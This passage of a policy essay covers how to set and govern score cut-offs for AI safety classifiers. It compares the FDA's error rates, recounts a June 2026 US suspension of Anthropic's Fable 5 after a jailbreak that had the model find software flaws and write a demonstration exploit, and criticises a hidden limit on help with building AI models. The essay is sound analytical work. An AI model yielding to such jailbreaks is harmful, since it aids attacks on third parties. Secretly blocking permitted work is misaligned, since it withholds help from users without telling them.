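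If the results are good enough, the developer can apply a looser cut-off to 1% of accounts, then 10%, then all of them. The first stage will include too few harmful requests to measure the miss rate, only about ten in 1% of a billion requests in the worked example. But it gives testers time to attack the live system before most attackers can use it. The developer should choose the accounts at random and not tell users which cut-off they have, because attackers would look for accounts with the looser one.

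When a developer tightens a cut-off in an emergency, the change should apply to all users at once. The developer can then keep the old cut-off running in the background to count how many more harmless requests the new one blocks.

For every change to the cut-off, the developer should log the event that prompted it, the old and new values, any change to the scope or the classifier, and the current estimates of the base rate, *H*, *B* and the separation. When new evidence changes one of those estimates, staff can recalculate the cut-off without reconstructing the original decision. The log would also show whether the developer acts on reasons to tighten more often than on reasons to loosen.

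Finally, each tightening should have a review date, perhaps 60 days away. If the developer tightened the cut-off because of one narrow jailbreak, the change should lapse on that date unless someone renews it with evidence, since a retrained classifier should have replaced it by then. Letting protections against biological weapons lapse automatically would be reckless, so the developer should instead have to make a new decision by that date and give written reasons. A looser cut-off should also expire if it depends on what a rival's service allows, because the rival may have since tightened its safeguards.

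Two months is a realistic period for this. Anthropic's retrained classifier began flagging more harmless coding requests on July 1, 2026, and its next major cybersecurity update came on September 1, two days after a 60-day limit would have expired.

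## Who should set the cut-off?

Companies have so far set their own cut-offs, using their own estimates of the harm from a miss and the loss from a wrongful block. But neither companies nor government agencies bear those losses in the same proportions as the public does.

### What each decider stands to lose

Blocked users complain, cancel or switch to a rival, so a developer bears much of the loss from a false positive. If the classifier misses a harmful request and the answer contributes to an attack, most of the harm falls on people who have never dealt with the company, and investigators may never connect the attack to its model.

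Suppose that, in the worked example, a developer loses $1 of the $2 that each false positive costs, and expects to pay for 1% of the harm from each miss. It will then treat a miss as 20,000 times as bad as a false positive, when the true figure is a million. Officials at an agency may have the opposite bias, because the public will blame them for an attack but few people will blame them for research that never happened. If they feel all of the harm from misses but only 2% of the loss from false positives, they will treat a miss as 50 million times as bad as a false positive.

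| Whose losses count | Score cut-off | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Total loss per billion requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | $267 million |
| The developer's | 2.80 | 0.25% | 42% | $850 million |
| The agency's | 0.20 | 42% | 0.25% | $850 million |

The two biases do equal damage here only because the example is symmetrical, but either one can more than triple the total loss.

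Courts could correct the developer's bias by making the developer pay for the harm it contributes to, but this works poorly for the largest disasters. Anthropic's investors valued it at $965 billion shortly before June 2026, so the company's entire value would have covered less than 5% of the damage from a $20 trillion disaster. For smaller attacks, a victim would have to prove that the model's answer made a difference, which is hard when the attacker had other tools.

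A developer can also become too strict if it fears the government more than it fears attacks. Officials react to the jailbreaks people show them, which may not be the most harmful, so the developer has good reason to fix an embarrassing weakness before a dangerous one.

### How a public body could derive its error rates

Drug regulators face a similar choice. Approving a drug that doesn't work resembles a miss, and rejecting one that does work resembles a false positive. By convention, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the chance that would minimize expected harm to patients. They got 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

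Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in an earlier paper with the same title. They used national data on deaths and disability to measure harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They put the harm from an ineffective drug with side effects at 0.07 per patient. For rejecting an effective drug, the harm per patient was the severity of the disease, given existing treatments. They assumed that, before its trial, a drug is as likely to work as not, and they counted harm to people in the trial and harm from delay to everyone waiting for the result. Then they chose the trial size and approval standard together.

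| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Chance of approving an ineffective drug | Chance of approving an effective drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 98.2% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

The calculation is nearly the same as the one for a classifier's cut-off. A trial's result acts as a score, centered on 0 for a drug that doesn't work and on *d* for one that does. The best standard for approval is *d*/2 − ln(*c*)/*d*, where *c* is the severity of the disease divided by the harm from side effects. For pancreatic cancer, *d* is about 2.8 and *c* about 10, which gives 0.60, close to Montazerhodjat and Lo's figure of 0.59.

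Their result for pancreatic cancer holds up well if the inputs are wrong. If side effects were ten times as harmful as they assumed and the trial stayed the same size, the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug would still be about 8%, roughly three times the conventional 2.5%. The prostate cancer result is more fragile. If side effects were only a quarter to a third as harmful as assumed, 2.5% would be about right.

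They also worked out what kind of disease the conventional 2.5% standard would be best for. Depending on the size of the trial, it would be one with a severity of 0.02 to 0.04 that affects 15,000 to 25,000 people. Almost all of the 25 leading causes of death they studied are more severe, and nearly all affect more people.

Critics of the FDA have long blamed its caution on incentives. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market think tank, argues that newspapers can find the victims when the agency approves a bad drug, but not when it rejects a good one and leaves the dead in an "invisible graveyard". The Mercatus Center, another free-market group, also attributes the agency's caution to fear of blame. The calculations support these critics for the deadliest diseases. But the conventional error rate is too lax for prostate cancer and diabetes, which fear of blame can't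 explain. The broader problem is using the same error rate for diseases that differ more than tenfold in severity.

A regulator could use the same method for AI, with a different error rate for each subject and level of capability, but it would have much worse data. The severity of pancreatic cancer is known fairly precisely from health statistics, whereas estimates of *H* can differ a hundredfold. Patients also bear both kinds of error in drug approval, so a regulator can ask them which they fear more. Most potential victims of a biological attack are not the scientists whom a classifier blocks, so a regulator would have to decide how to weigh one group against the other.

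### The June 2026 suspension

The US government had no such method when it intervened over Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, had got Fable 5 to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the researchers' technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it.

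Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on June 11 during a White House call about something else, according to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

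On Friday, June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. At 5:21 p.m. the company received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that banned exports of both models without a license. The order treated use by any foreign national as an export, even inside the United States and even by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

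Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still retrained Fable 5's classifier, which then blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards.

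The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. Four days later, Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models came back with added limitations.

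Retraining made sense for Anthropic, and probably for its users, since a few more wrongful blocks were better than no Fable 5. But the change reflected what the government would accept more than what attackers could do.

### The government's case and its critics

Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Lutnick's stated reason for the controls was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Other officials cited Anthropic's conduct. One accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Fox Business' sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on advanced AI, signed on June 2. Bracy quotes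 another official in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details on their first call.

The two sides also disagreed about what the jailbreak did. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known. It later reported that the Commerce Department's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. That judgment would be surprising if anyone had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, but it comes from Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, not from the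 researchers themselves.

The government may also have had a concern that a stricter classifier couldn't address. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes fears about access to Mythos itself. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so keeping it from foreign governments depends mainly on whom Anthropic gives access and how well it protects its systems.

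About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", that the best open Chinese models were only months behind American ones, and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the administration had wanted to block Americans too and had used export law to do it. He compared the order to US controls on encryption software in the early 1990s, many of which the government later loosened.

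Other critics objected to the process. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* criticizes the government for acting on a third party's claim without notice or published criteria. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government hadn't released the order. Export control experts told Freifeld and Shepardson that the rules don't cover remote access, which is how people generally use AI models. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

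The critics' objections to the process are more convincing than their objections to the decision to act. An official who believes that a model's full hacking abilities are open to everyone can't wait weeks for proof, because attackers may already be using them. But a person close to Anthropic told Freifeld and Shepardson that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release before the order. After the order took effect, someone could have compared Fable 5 with weaker models on the same tasks within days, but the controls lasted 18 days.

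Export law also gave the government only a blunt tool. In the worked example, withdrawing the model costs $2 billion per billion requests. That is better than leaving the cut-off at 1.5 only if each miss does about 14 times as much harm as the developer assumed. Even then, lowering the cut-off to 0.62 would reduce the total loss to about $780 million. A brief withdrawal makes more sense when only retraining can stop a jailbreak, because retraining takes time.

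### When strictness suits the company

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden limit on help with building frontier AI models, a safeguard that reverses the usual incentive. After users protested, Anthropic quickly promised to make the limit visible.

Such a limit can have a good safety reason, since a model that speeds up AI research could help people build dangerous systems sooner. But some of the people it blocks are building products that compete with Claude. Anthropic might have gained when this safeguard mistakenly blocked an engineer at a rival company, whereas it risks losing a customer when a biology classifier mistakenly blocks a scientist. The classifiers that stop people from copying Claude's abilities through bulk requests raise the same problem, although those requests harm Anthropic more directly.

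Hiding the limits also removed the main check on overly strict classifiers. Users reported Fable 5's mistakes in biology within a day because the app showed them when it switched models. An engineer who gets a subtly worse answer can't report a false positive, so Anthropic would have had less evidence of its classifier's mistakes and less pressure to correct them.

Anthropic's motives aren't clear from the episode, but its quick reversal suggests that criticism can restrain a developer once people know what to criticize. A reasonable rule would let developers keep a cut-off score secret but require them to tell users when a safeguard has changed the answer they received. If a safeguard also hinders competitors, someone outside the company should also review its scope.

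### What the law requires

Three US states and the European Union have rules for developers of the most advanced models. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the AI Act.

| Law or code | Main duties | Numbers it sets |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents | Reports within 15 days |
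| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents | Reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, plus independent audits | An audit every year, starting in 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Define acceptable risk, keep safeguards robust, report serious incidents | Reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

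None of them sets a maximum rate of misses or false positives. SB 53 comes closest to describing a tolerable level of harm, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But it doesn't give an acceptable probability for such an event, which a developer would also need to calculate a cut-off.

The EU code goes further by calling for each developer to state in advance what level of risk it will accept, and to leave a margin for uncertainty about the model and its safeguards. The developer still chooses the level, and can define it by what the model can do instead of by how much harm to expect.

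Laws that make companies keep their own promises can also discourage precise ones. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that its classifiers will miss fewer than 1% of harmful requests in a standard test, and another promises "robust" classifiers. If both miss 3%, a state can easily show that the first developer broke its promise. The second is safer from fines even though its users and the public know less about how well its classifiers work. Lawmakers could remove this advantage by requiring every developer to report the same types of error rates.

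### Comparing the candidates

Each possible decider has some of the information needed to set a cut-off, but also a reason to get it wrong.

| Candidate | What it knows best | How it is likely to err |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its classifier, traffic and capability tests | Too loose, unless strictness protects its business or wards off the government |
| Regulator | What the public will tolerate, and secret intelligence about attackers | Too strict after a scare |
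| Industry body | Jailbreaks and defenses at several companies | Too loose if all its members gain from it |
| Independent auditor | The error rates it has measured | In favor of whoever pays it |
| Customer | What its own false positives cost | Too loose |

A regulator can also have a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This doesn't prove the June order was retaliation, but a government in a public dispute with a company needs published criteria to show that it would treat that company's rivals the same way.

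An industry standard would let companies tighten their thresholds together without losing customers to one another. Anthropic is drafting a jailbreak severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Amazon technique would probably have scored zero for capability gain on that scale, and so received the lowest rating, CJS-0. That would have quickly given officials a reason not to suspend the model. However, Anthropic published the scale after the dispute, and the companies that would apply it sell the affected models. The scale also rates only jailbreaks, so it can't determine how many harmless requests to block.

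Auditors are better suited to measuring a cut-off's effects than to choosing it. An auditor can run a classifier on a private test set and report, for example, that it misses 2% of harmful requests and blocks 7% of harmless ones. Whether those rates are acceptable depends on how much harm the public will tolerate, which auditors have no special authority to decide.

Customers often know *B* better than anyone. A bank can estimate what it loses when a model refuses to check its code, but most of the harm from a miss may fall on other companies' systems. Developers should therefore let customers tighten their own cut-offs freely, as a school might, but loosen them only within limits that someone else has set. Verified-access programs already offer a version of this limited loosening.

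### Dividing the decision

No candidate has both the information and the authority to make the whole decision. A public body could decide how much harm is tolerable, developers could work out the cut-off that keeps harm within that limit, and auditors could check the result. British nuclear regulation already works roughly this way, with public limits on the risk of death and operators responsible for meeting them.

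The public body would need to state its decision in terms that still make sense when classifiers change. It couldn't usefully set a cut-off score, because a developer can rescale its scores without changing what it blocks. Setting a maximum miss rate would be better, but a fixed limit can be too loose for a more capable classifier. Suppose the law allowed every classifier to miss 6.7% of harmful requests. In the worked example, a developer with a separation of 4 could set its cut-off at 2.5 and miss 67 harmful requests per billion, although the best cut-off for that classifier would miss only 23.

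The body could instead state how many harmless requests are worth blocking to stop one harmful one, and set a ceiling on total expected harm. With a ratio of a million to one, a developer with a separation of 3 would block 6.7% of harmless requests, and one with a separation of 4 would block 2.3%. The developer with the better classifier would annoy fewer users and miss fewer attacks, so every company would have a reason to improve. The ratio should differ by subject and rise when tests show that a model can do more harm than the alternatives.

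Developers could still manipulate the result through their estimates. If a company claimed that harmful requests were ten times rarer than they are, the formula would give a cut-off of 2.27, and the classifier would miss 23% of harmful requests instead of 6.7%. Auditors would therefore need to examine samples of real traffic, review the written scope and test the classifier. The body would also need its own staff to check estimates of *H*, or it would approve whatever figure the developer supplied.

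Anthropic has offered some of what this would require. After the June dispute, it promised to give the government early access to models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help with testing, report significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. It also asked for legal rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. But the promises are voluntary, and none of them specifies how much harm is acceptable.

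A public body would still need emergency powers, because a developer might refuse to fix a dangerous jailbreak. An emergency order should identify the technique so that the developer can reproduce it. If the developer can block the affected subject separately, the order should cover only that subject. Government testers should immediately try the same task on weaker models to see whether the model adds to what attackers can already do. The order should lapse after perhaps 14 days unless the body publishes evidence that it does, without details that would help attackers.
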